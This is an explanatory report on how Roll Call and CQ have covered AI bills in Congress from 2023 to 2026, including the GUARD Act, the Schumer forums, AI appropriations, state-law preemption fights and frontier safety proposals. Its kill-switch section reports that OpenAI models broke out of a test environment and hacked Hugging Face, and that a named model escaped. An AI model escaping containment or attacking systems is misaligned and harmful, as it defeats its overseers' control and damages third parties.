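# Roll Call and CQ's coverage of AI legislation in the US Congress

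## What are Roll Call and CQ, and how do they follow a bill?

Roll Call is a newspaper about the United States Congress. Congressional Quarterly (CQ) is a subscription service that reports on Congress and tracks its bills. They share a Washington newsroom, CQ Roll Call, and an owner, FiscalNote, which sells policy data and software. Since 2023, their reporters have covered Congress's attempts to legislate on artificial intelligence. Their readers include many of the people who write and lobby on those bills.

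The founders of CQ and Roll Call were interested in very different things about Congress. Nelson Poynter, from a Florida newspaper family, started CQ with his wife Henrietta in 1945. According to CQ Roll Call's *History* page, he planned to give local newspapers detailed information about Congress to use in their own reporting. Poynter thought the government would never set up a proper check on itself and that foundations were too timid to do it, so the job fell to "a private enterprise beholden to its clients." Sid Yudain, a congressman's press secretary, launched Roll Call in 1955 on a budget of $90 to publish stories about the people on Capitol Hill. Although he recalled, in a remark still on Roll Call's website, that news about legislation "bored me, and I think bored most people," the paper now publishes a good deal of it.

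The Economist Group, publisher of *The Economist*, acquired Roll Call in full in 1993, bought CQ in 2009 and merged the two. In July 2018 Roll Call reported that the group was selling the merged business. The group's chief executive, Chris Stibbs, said the business was robust but that he had struggled to see how it could keep growing. The buyer, FiscalNote, was a five-year-old company that used computer programs to collect legislative data and forecast what Congress would do, and sold software that advocacy groups use to contact officials. It completed the purchase on August 20, 2018, for $180 million in cash and equity (FiscalNote, 2018). The Economist Group took an 18 percent stake in FiscalNote as part of the deal, and FiscalNote promised to uphold the newsroom's editorial independence.

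Tim Hwang, FiscalNote's founder, told Roll Call at the time that his data company wanted reporters because computers are good at gathering data and finding patterns, but "a computer can't tell a narrative." The two halves of the business divide the work on a bill in roughly this way.

### What is free, what is paid, and who writes it

Roll Call's website is free and has a technology section, newsletters and podcasts, including CQ Budget. CQ is the paid service, and in 2018 Roll Call reported that it had more than 40 print and online products. The main one is CQ.com, which the company's history page describes as combining breaking news, bill tracking and profiles of members. Subscribers can also get a magazine about who shapes legislation and how, and schedules and reports from the House and Senate floors, committee meetings and hearings. FiscalNote now also includes CQ's analysis in its own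 platform, PolicyNote.

The customers have changed since Poynter's day. FiscalNote described CQ Roll Call in 2018 as serving "government and political professionals." Roll Call lists its readers as congressional offices, federal agencies, large companies, trade associations, law and lobbying firms, the media and universities. Some of these readers stand to gain or lose money depending on whether the bills pass.

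Most of CQ's text is behind the paywall, so an outsider can mainly judge Roll Call. Less of the news coverage is hidden than this suggests, because the two staffs write for each other's publications and some stories are syndicated with "CQ-Roll Call" in the byline. The tracking tools are almost entirely closed to non-subscribers.

Roll Call's *Masthead* page, its published staff list, showed six senior writers and 21 staff writers in April 2024. In May 2026 it showed three and 23, so the total barely changed. A separate legislative analysis desk had 18 people on both dates, while the number of its reporters with committees in their titles rose from one to three. The number of editors below the managing editors fell from nine in May 2026 to six in September, when the page also showed a new publisher and a new chief executive of FiscalNote.

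Neither full list gives anyone's subject. Gopal Ratnam, who covered technology, was among the senior writers in 2024 but is not on the May 2026 list. Most of the 2026 AI stories that turn up in a search are by Allison Mollenkamp, a staff writer. Roll Call's *Allison Mollenkamp* page shows ten articles from late April to early October 2026. Six have AI or chatbots in the headline, including one she wrote with a colleague, and the rest are about prediction markets, export enforcement and a cybersecurity law. So one reporter, who also covers other subjects, writes most of the free AI coverage.

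### The steps of a bill

Members of Congress often circulate a discussion draft, which is proposed text for comment, before they introduce a bill. The draft has no bill number, so a tracker organized by number can't list it, and news of it has to come from a reporter or a leak.

The formal record begins when a member introduces the bill, which gets a number starting with S. in the Senate or H.R. in the House and goes to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings. To advance the bill, it holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The bill then goes on a calendar for a floor vote, which may never happen. If it passes, the other chamber must pass it too, the two must agree on identical wording, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A bill that has not completed these steps when a two-year Congress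 ends expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027.

Even a signed law may do little without money. Many bills authorize spending, which only permits it, and the money itself comes through appropriations, the annual bills that fund federal agencies. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a free table from a Washington think tank, has a column for funding. Its entry for the American Leadership in AI Act shows $300 million a year authorized for AI research at the Department of Energy, but appropriators would still have to provide that money every year. For most of the AI bills in the table, the column reads "No direct appropriations."

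### One bill, from introduction to the calendar

The GUARD Act, S. 3062, would ban children from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or an emotional relationship. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored it. Free sites reproduce the bill's official action log, and the entries below come from wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* page.

| Date | What the log records | What it means |
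|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Introduced, read twice, referred to the Judiciary Committee | Hawley files the bill with five cosponsors |
| April 30, 2026 | Ordered reported favorably, with a substitute amendment | The committee replaces the entire text at a markup and votes to send it on |
| May 11, 2026 | Reported by Senator Grassley, without written report | The committee's chairman files the new text with no document explaining it |
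| After filing | Placed on the Senate calendar, No. 406 | The full Senate may take it up, with no date set |

This is accurate but rather bare. The April entry has no vote count, no names apart from the committee's, and no description of what the substitute changed. Roll Call reported all three the same afternoon. The committee had voted 22-0. The substitute limited the age checks to companion chatbots, dropping the requirement for general ones, and softened the criminal provision on sexual conversations with minors. The old text would have punished a company for offering a chatbot that merely posed a risk of such conversations.

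Roll Call posted Mollenkamp's *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee* at 2:03 p.m. and updated it at 3:56, and the amendment seems to have come out in between. The first version described a bill with $100,000 penalties, age checks for chatbots in general and a reminder every 30 minutes that the user was talking to a machine. The updated version described a $250,000 penalty, narrower age checks and a single reminder at the start of each conversation. ArcaMax, a site that republishes syndicated articles, still carries the first version, which describes terms the committee had just discarded.

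The updated account closely matches the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), the official reported text, which prints the old and new wording together, but it leaves out some important details. Roll Call wrote that the bill would make it a crime to "knowingly" provide a prohibited chatbot. The text also covers "reckless disregard," which is easier for a prosecutor to prove. The $250,000 is a maximum for each offense, so a company's total exposure could be far larger or smaller than that figure. The story also gives no test for telling a companion from a general chatbot, although the narrowing of the bill depends on that distinction. Under the bill, a companion simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also either show persistent affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or present a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social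 entity. A general assistant that people confide in could plausibly fall inside or outside that definition.

Roll Call also left out what the bill would do to state laws. Whether federal law should override state law on the same matter, known as preemption, has become one of the main disputes over AI in Congress. The GUARD Act mostly avoids preemption by letting states enforce any law that protects chatbot users at least as much as the federal one. Other bills would preempt more. For example, the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital replicas of people's voices and faces, would preempt state laws on the subject except those already in place on January 2, 2025.

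The news story is most useful on the politics. Mollenkamp's reporting makes clear that the bill was still disputed despite the 22-0 vote. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but said he still had "questions and concerns" about privacy and data security. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that age checks would force AI firms to store sensitive documents that criminals would try to steal. Mollenkamp also reported that NetChoice had sued over state age-verification laws on free-speech grounds and had won some of those cases, at least temporarily. Three Democrats used the debate to call for repeal of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a cosponsor, predicted that the industry would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" against the bill.

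None of this is in the action log, and the committee filed no written report that might have explained its thinking. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) announced the same unanimous vote, but a sponsor's press release is unlikely to include the arguments against his bill.

Still, neither version of the news story explains who wanted the bill narrowed or why, which a reporter in the room is well placed to find out. Blumenthal's forecast is the only evidence on the bill's prospects. Nobody in the story speaks for the Senate's leaders, who decide what reaches the floor, and the story doesn't mention the House, where members introduced a companion bill on the day of the markup. A free tracker, congressdocket.vercel.app's *GUARD Act* page, lists that House bill, H.R. 8623, and its referral to two committees.

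The story did mention a rival chatbot bill, which Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had introduced that week. It would require family accounts with parental controls for children under 13 but would not require age verification. LaCasse reported in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that Cruz's committee advanced it on August 5. By then the House had passed a children's online safety package with its own chatbot disclosure rules. Hawley's bill was therefore competing for floor time with other bills on much the same problem, which a reader following only S. 3062 could easily miss.

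### CQ's tracking and the free alternatives

CQ Roll Call's history page calls CQ.com "the only service that covers every legislative action in Congress" with news, bill tracking and other features. The claim depends heavily on that combination, because Congress.gov, the official site, also records every formal action on every bill and is free. Congress.gov is the best source for a bill's current status, but it gives little detail about each step. Official text can also lag. The Government Publishing Office's record of the amended GUARD Act is dated May 13, nearly two weeks after Roll Call described the changes.

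Free trackers try to fill the gap by sorting and summarizing bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) arranges AI bills by theme, pairs House and Senate versions, and notes that it covers only selected topics. Its August 3 edition still listed the GUARD Act as "Introduced," almost three months after the committee had reported it. Perhaps Steptoe uses that label for everything short of a floor vote (it did record the House package's passage in June). Either way, a bill that had cleared committee unanimously had the same label as dozens that had not advanced. The one-line description mentioned age verification and disclosures but omitted the bill's central provision, the ban on minors.

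The American Action Forum's table is more detailed. Each entry explains what a bill would do, how agencies would carry it out and who would enforce it, and the summary of Cruz's bill is fuller than Roll Call's. The think tank says it updates the table every two weeks from Congress.gov, but the status column contains only links to the bills. Some entries are also out of date. The one for the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, still describes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate removed before the bill became law. Another entry, for a bill on blockchains, contains text about foreign AI products that appears to belong to a different bill.

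For someone following a handful of AI bills, Congress.gov and Roll Call's free stories will cover most needs, with the Forum's table as a first guide to what a bill contains. Paying for CQ makes the most sense for a lobbyist or an agency that is watching dozens of bills and needs to know about a markup before it happens and about an amendment within the hour. CQ has committee and floor reporters whose job titles fit that work, but only subscribers can see how fast and accurate their tracking is.

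## What did they report about the Senate forums, hearings and spending bills from 2023 to 2025?

### The closed forums

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate, invited technology executives, labor leaders and civil rights advocates to a series of private meetings on AI, which he called AI Insight Forums. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The four wanted to educate their colleagues while working on their own proposals. According to NBC Bay Area, the guests at the first forum, on September 13, included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, and Schumer said more than 60 senators attended. He said that holding it in private allowed an open discussion.

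Reporters had to work from what people told them afterwards. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) draws on two briefings by Schumer and on remarks by Musk, Young and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the group Humane Intelligence. Schumer said he had asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI and that "every single person raised their hands." That is weak evidence of agreement, since someone who wanted strict licensing and someone who wanted a few voluntary standards could both raise a hand. Schumer conceded that opinions differed on a plan by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley for a new agency to license some AI, but he didn't tell reporters who supported or opposed it.

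Schumer mentioned that one participant had proposed a $32 billion fund for AI, but he didn't say who. Chowdhury told reporters it was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI and security. The same figure later appeared in the Senate's own plans.

Roll Call's story on the first forum included no complaints about the closed doors or the guest list, and it mentioned Hawley only for his licensing idea. Hawley did criticize the event, calling it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age," as Confino (2023) reported for *Fortune* in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*. A search turns up no other Roll Call story on that forum, though CQ may have written more for subscribers.

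The organizers did publish some material. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* is a transcript of Schumer talking to reporters outside the first forum, which he called "amazing and historic." After the second, his office posted *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, with contributions from the investor Marc Andreessen, a labor federation's technology institute, the AI researcher Stella Biderman and others. Such statements give each guest's position but are much less useful for learning what senators asked or whether anyone changed their mind.

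### A public hearing

Altman had also testified in public that May, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Roll Call's reporters could quote him asking for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, whereas in September they had only Schumer's remark that "some people mentioned licensing."

Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023) also reported where the witnesses disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself." Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level organization because there were so many different risks. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked an OpenAI music program for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and she pressed Altman on how artists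 would get paid. He replied that "there's a lot of ways this can happen." Altman also conceded that he didn't think AI companies could claim the legal shield that Section 230 gives websites.

Readers can check quotations from the hearing against the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official record, which runs to more than 1,480 pages including letters and other attached documents. For the first forum, the public has only what Schumer and the guests chose to say about it.

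A weakness of the story is that Roll Call took the industry's request for regulation more or less at face value. It quoted Senator Dick Durbin marveling that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them," but included nobody raising the obvious worry that a licensing system might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

It also quotes Heinrich as saying "We should move in this Congress," though he warned against rushing and declined to give a timeline. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the comprehensive AI legislation that he, Schumer, Young and Rounds had been discussing.

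### The roadmap and its $32 billion

On May 15, 2024, the same four senators published a roadmap of AI proposals for Senate committees to take up and endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) traced the figure to the 2021 final report of Schmidt's commission, which fits what Chowdhury had said outside the forum.

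The roadmap had no legal force, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the $32 billion. The senators asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to help draft "emergency appropriations language" to close the gap between existing research spending and the target at several agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops ways to measure and test AI systems. Congress can generally exempt emergency money from its limits on annual spending.

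Roll Call reported the emergency request but not how much the government was already spending, so readers couldn't tell how much of the $32 billion would be new. Its opening sentence also too narrowly described the money as for "AI systems." *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) noted that some of it would go to broader priorities, such as carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research.

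The harshest criticism in Roll Call's story came from Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who said the roadmap read as if "Sam Altman and Big Tech lobbyists" had written it. Young predicted that the House would receive it very well, and Schumer thought Speaker Mike Johnson was "very interested" in making the effort bipartisan. Neither cited a commitment from anyone who controlled House spending, and Congress never passed the emergency money.

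After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that the 2024 election was likely to be one of the most critical areas for guardrails. The roadmap's release coincided with a markup of three bills on AI in elections, which Roll Call covered at the end of its story on the roadmap. One bill would have banned deepfakes of candidates for federal office, but none of the three became law.

### AI in the spending bills themselves

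A search found no Roll Call or CQ story on AI in the annual spending bills. The budget is one of CQ's specialties, so such stories may well exist behind its paywall. Readers of only the free coverage would have read about the request for $32 billion, but probably not about what Congress provided. Official documents and specialist groups are the sources for that information.

Many of the AI provisions in these spending bills are small and rather odd. The Federation of American Scientists compiled those in the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2024. The provisions included money for a robotic dairy milker and an instruction to the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate AI tools for checking food labels.

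The most important item for AI safety was $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Young, Heinrich and Rounds all praised it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. But the same year's budget cut NIST's overall funding. According to the science policy service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), NIST's director said the agency had to freeze hiring, take fewer students and postdocs, and scale back some programs.

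Funding did not surge the following year either. The fiscal 2025 law largely carried the 2024 arrangements forward, as a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, explained. The coalition was pressing Congress to give NIST an additional $47.7 million, far below the scale of the roadmap.

For fiscal 2026 President Trump proposed deep cuts to science agencies, and Congress mostly refused. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, set out the main figures in the package:

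| Recipient | Amount | Part named for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | $1.85 billion, about $392 million more than in 2025 | At least $55 million for AI measurement science; up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $30 million for a pilot that gives researchers access to shared AI resources |

Lau and colleagues treated the money as still pending. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, posted a letter in April confirming that Congress appropriated the $1.85 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee gives the same total and says the money will maintain American leadership in fields such as AI, though $175 million of it goes to a program for manufacturers.

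The amounts named for AI total less than $100 million. This is far from a full count of federal spending on AI, because agencies also pay for AI work out of their general research budgets. Still, the center that tests AI models may receive only "up to" $10 million, the same figure Congress gave its predecessor two years earlier.

### The attempt to stop state AI laws

Congress's biggest AI dispute of 2025 was also over part of a budget bill. On May 13 a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who opposed the moratorium. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

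Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can't use it for provisions that have nothing to do with the budget, so a plain ban on state AI laws looked vulnerable. On June 5 Republicans on Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee released a version that tied the ban to money. Jacob Fulton explained in Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) that the bill would add $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, a federal program to expand high-speed internet, and that places that wanted the money would have to pause their AI regulations.

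Fulton checked how much pressure this would put on states. A committee aide had said the condition would also apply to BEAD money that the government had not yet obligated, meaning legally committed. Fulton pointed out that the agency in charge had announced in December 2024 that it had obligated all of the program's more than $42 billion. If that was right, the condition would have reached little beyond the new $500 million. But the Commerce Department was changing the program's rules that same week, and Fulton left open how much the states stood to lose.

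He was less clear about the length of the pause, writing that the new text "drops the 10-year moratorium" when, by Cantwell's account, the Senate version also lasted ten years. The new text instead let states avoid the pause by turning down the money.

Roll Call also confirmed a report in Punchbowl, a rival outlet, that Hawley planned to work with Democrats on an amendment to remove the provision and force a vote during the "vote-a-rama," the long run of amendment votes before a budget bill passes. The report proved mostly right, though Blackburn and Cantwell led the successful amendment. It passed 99-1 on July 1, as Record Vote Number 363, according to the Senate's entry reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) identified the one senator who voted to keep the provision as Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican.

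Cruz must therefore have voted to strike his own committee's language, and the 99-1 vote overstates how many senators had turned against the idea. The draft from Senator Blackburn's office has one operative line, "Strike section 40012," and describes its purpose as removing the section on "support for artificial intelligence." Someone searching a bill tracker for state laws or a moratorium could easily miss it.

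A news story would have been especially useful for this vote, but a search turns up none from Roll Call. Three months later, the paper referred to it as a nearly unanimous Senate vote "this summer," without giving the count.

### The October 2025 survey

Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, published on October 9, 2025, surveyed AI legislation. It contrasted Cruz's push for light regulation with proposals from members of both parties who wanted more.

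| Proposal | Sponsors named | What Roll Call reported about its prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year waivers from federal rules for AI companies | Cruz | Industry support, but unclear whether he could gather enough backing |
| A fund, paid for by AI companies, for retraining and unemployment benefits | Mark Kelly | Not yet a bill; industry opposed |
| Liability for AI companies under product safety laws | Durbin, Hawley | Unlikely to win the Trump administration's approval |
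| Energy Department testing of advanced AI | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| Age checks and parental consent for companion chatbots | Jon Husted | No forecast |
| Checks on algorithms used in decisions such as hiring and housing | Yvette Clarke | No forecast |
| A ban on discriminatory algorithms | Edward Markey | A supporter expected him to reintroduce it soon |

Kelly's plan got the most space, although it was the only one of the seven not yet written as a bill. An anonymous industry lobbyist called its tone "hostile" and the fund "not a fully baked idea." The criticism is hard to weigh without knowing which companies the lobbyist works for. But Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, who liked the plan, also said it wasn't clear how the fund would work, so the second complaint at least seems fair. The other outside sources were the technology trade group NetChoice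 and the American Civil Liberties Union.

Roll Call quoted no AI safety researcher. It briefly described the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have had the government test advanced systems for risks such as loss of control, but included no comment on the bill from anyone outside Congress. The bill had gone to the committee chaired by Cruz, who wanted fewer rules for AI companies. This was the most important fact about its chances, but it was easy to overlook because the story mentioned the referral and Cruz's position far apart and didn't connect them.

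The survey was right that chatbots and children were becoming a concern for both parties. Husted's bill gained a House companion in January 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. But the chatbot bill the Judiciary Committee approved that April was Hawley's GUARD Act, introduced nearly three weeks after the survey appeared. Roll Call had also reported that Cruz was still interested in a moratorium on state AI laws but hadn't said how he would pass one. Proposals to preempt those laws were back before Congress in 2026.

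## How have they covered AI safety bills and state laws in 2026?

### The draft that would override state laws

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft with four colleagues. The draft revived the attempt in the House to override state AI laws and added safety rules for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Roll Call covered it that afternoon in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

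The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also cover the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, which would burden a company near the revenue threshold much more than the largest developers. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), published in the trade publication Nextgov, also reports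 the three-year limit and notes that the draft would write existing federal programs into law.

Roll Call's most useful work was on the preemption clause. An explanatory document from Trahan's office said the bill would preempt a California law on disclosing training data, but that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Mollenkamp pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction. The three safety laws would therefore be overridden too, which someone who read only the sponsor's document might easily have missed. The document did say, however, that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

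Two safety advocates objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake," and Roll Call reported that his group was already running ads in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. His objection is harder to assess because the draft would not preempt laws on the use of AI, and many child safety laws are probably of that kind. Still, a state rule that chatbots must not encourage self-harm may in practice regulate how developers train them. Roll Call reported that critics expected the clause to preempt more than its wording suggests, and they may have had cases like this in mind.

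The prospects were poor from the start. The day before the release, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* said it was "hard for us to imagine a deal coming together." In August, The Center Square, a news service, reported that no federal AI framework had advanced out of committee in either chamber.

### Deepfakes and another route to preemption

The NO FAKES Act would give people an intellectual property right in their voice and appearance. It would penalize both those who distribute unauthorized AI replicas and platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove them. It would exempt parody, news and documentaries. A platform could owe up to $750,000 per work.

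The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on June 18. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) both said it advanced "unanimously," but it was a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri had voiced concerns. Most of the senators' concerns were about free speech, and they could matter a good deal on the Senate floor.

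In August, Steptoe's tracker listed the 2025 version of the act, S. 1367, as "Introduced." The committee had approved a new version under a different number, S. 4591, so anyone following only the old number would have missed the vote.

The technology industry was split. TikTok and YouTube supported the bill, while NetChoice said it would push platforms to remove lawful material and would fail to set a uniform national standard. Roll Call didn't explain the second complaint, but it probably refers to the bill's exemption for older state laws, which would cover the 2024 Tennessee law that the bill partly copies.

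Blackburn's spokesperson also told Roll Call that the senator was negotiating with the White House on a larger package that would override state laws on some AI subjects and include the deepfakes bill, age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act. So by mid-June there were at least two plans to preempt state laws, and this one had no published text.

### The kill switch

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies,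 including a loss of control. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million.

The sponsors' own account, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), matches this and adds that the department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call gave less detail on who the bill would cover, reporting only that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would set the rules. A press article reposted by Lieu's office, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, said the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology and, generally, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. It also mentioned a duty to report incidents, which Roll Call left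 out.

The choice of CISA may be a political problem for the bill. In its June story on the Obernolte-Trahan draft, Roll Call reported that objections to the agency were helping to hold up renewal of a law on sharing cyber threat information. It didn't mention those objections in July, when Lieu and Moran proposed giving the agency more power. Roll Call still described the law as "stuck in Senate stalemate" in an October headline.

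The July story is also weak on the technology. It described the attacker as a combination of "OpenAI's GPT" and an unreleased model, although GPT is a family of models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol as a model that had escaped, and asked what a kill switch would mean and what might be wrong with the idea. Roll Call didn't address either question. A company can presumably switch off a model running on its own servers, but it is much less clear how it would stop a stolen copy, or one that the model had placed on someone else's machines.

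### Two headlines on September 15

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. On September 15, Roll Call and Axios published stories less than an hour apart about how Congress was responding, with nearly opposite headlines.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) relied largely on the people who decide what gets a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police." President Trump had called the issue a "hoax." John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect a solution to reach a vote, and Cruz doubted his committee could get bipartisan agreement. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, was outside the main negotiations and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

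Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, focused mainly on members who wanted a vote. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938, their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Axios also pointed to Lieu and Moran, to a new caucus with a founder from each party, and to Obernolte and Trahan, whose proposal it now called the Frontier Act. Solender argued that the parties still cooperate in crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack.

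The stories disagree less than their headlines suggest. Axios acknowledged that Johnson had signaled no House action before a recess lasting until after Election Day, and Roll Call listed several of the same bipartisan bills. The next day, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) took a middle position, finding lawmakers more willing to regulate but warning that the path might not be quick.

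Roll Call was right for the following weeks. On September 28, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election. The next day, Johnson left a White House meeting with technology executives without committing to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

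On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Cruz blocked it. Roll Call opened its story by saying the Senate "took a pass on even considering" the bill, which makes one senator's objection sound like the whole chamber's decision. The rest of the story is better and gives Cruz's reasons. He said the bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and to the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges," and that any federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

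By the end of September Roll Call's readers could see that the sponsors also disagreed about which part of the government should be in charge:

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main requirement or power | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan | Commerce Department | Published safety frameworks; three-year preemption | No sign of enough support to pass |
| Lieu-Moran | Homeland Security | Shutdown orders | Sponsors seeking support |
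| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy Department | Testing of advanced AI | Sponsors seeking a vote |
| Warner | New AI Safety Board within Commerce | Enforceable standards; access to models 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz |
| Thune-Klobuchar | Not public | Not public | Still being written |

### What a bill database would miss

The last bill in the table, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, may have mattered most because Thune, the South Dakota Republican who leads the Senate, largely controls its schedule. He told Roll Call on September 15 that the bill was the "right approach," but added that "we'll see" if it got any traction. Aides said it built on an earlier Thune-Klobuchar bill that had cleared committee in the previous Congress. A database could not yet list the new bill, only the earlier one.

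MLex, a regulatory news service, and Semafor both reported this news before Roll Call. MLex's *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Klobuchar had said in July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. On September 10, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill might be introduced as early as the following week. Semafor's sources called it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. On September 29, Cruz, the third senator involved, said he was still working on it. Roll Call, however, quoted Thune's own doubts, which proved more accurate than the sources' optimism.

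Several senators also told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, although many members were expressing urgency about it in public. No official record would show what was discussed at the lunch. But the senators' accounts are only modest evidence about the bill's chances, because Thune could negotiate with Klobuchar without raising the subject there.

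### After the midterms

A limited search found no Roll Call story on AI from after the November elections, but some may well exist, and CQ may have covered the subject for subscribers. Other outlets describe lawmakers as having moved on to planning for the next Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. Axios's "bipartisan moment" may therefore still produce results in 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) wrote for the legal site Lawfare that the midterms could bring a federal standard but wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws.

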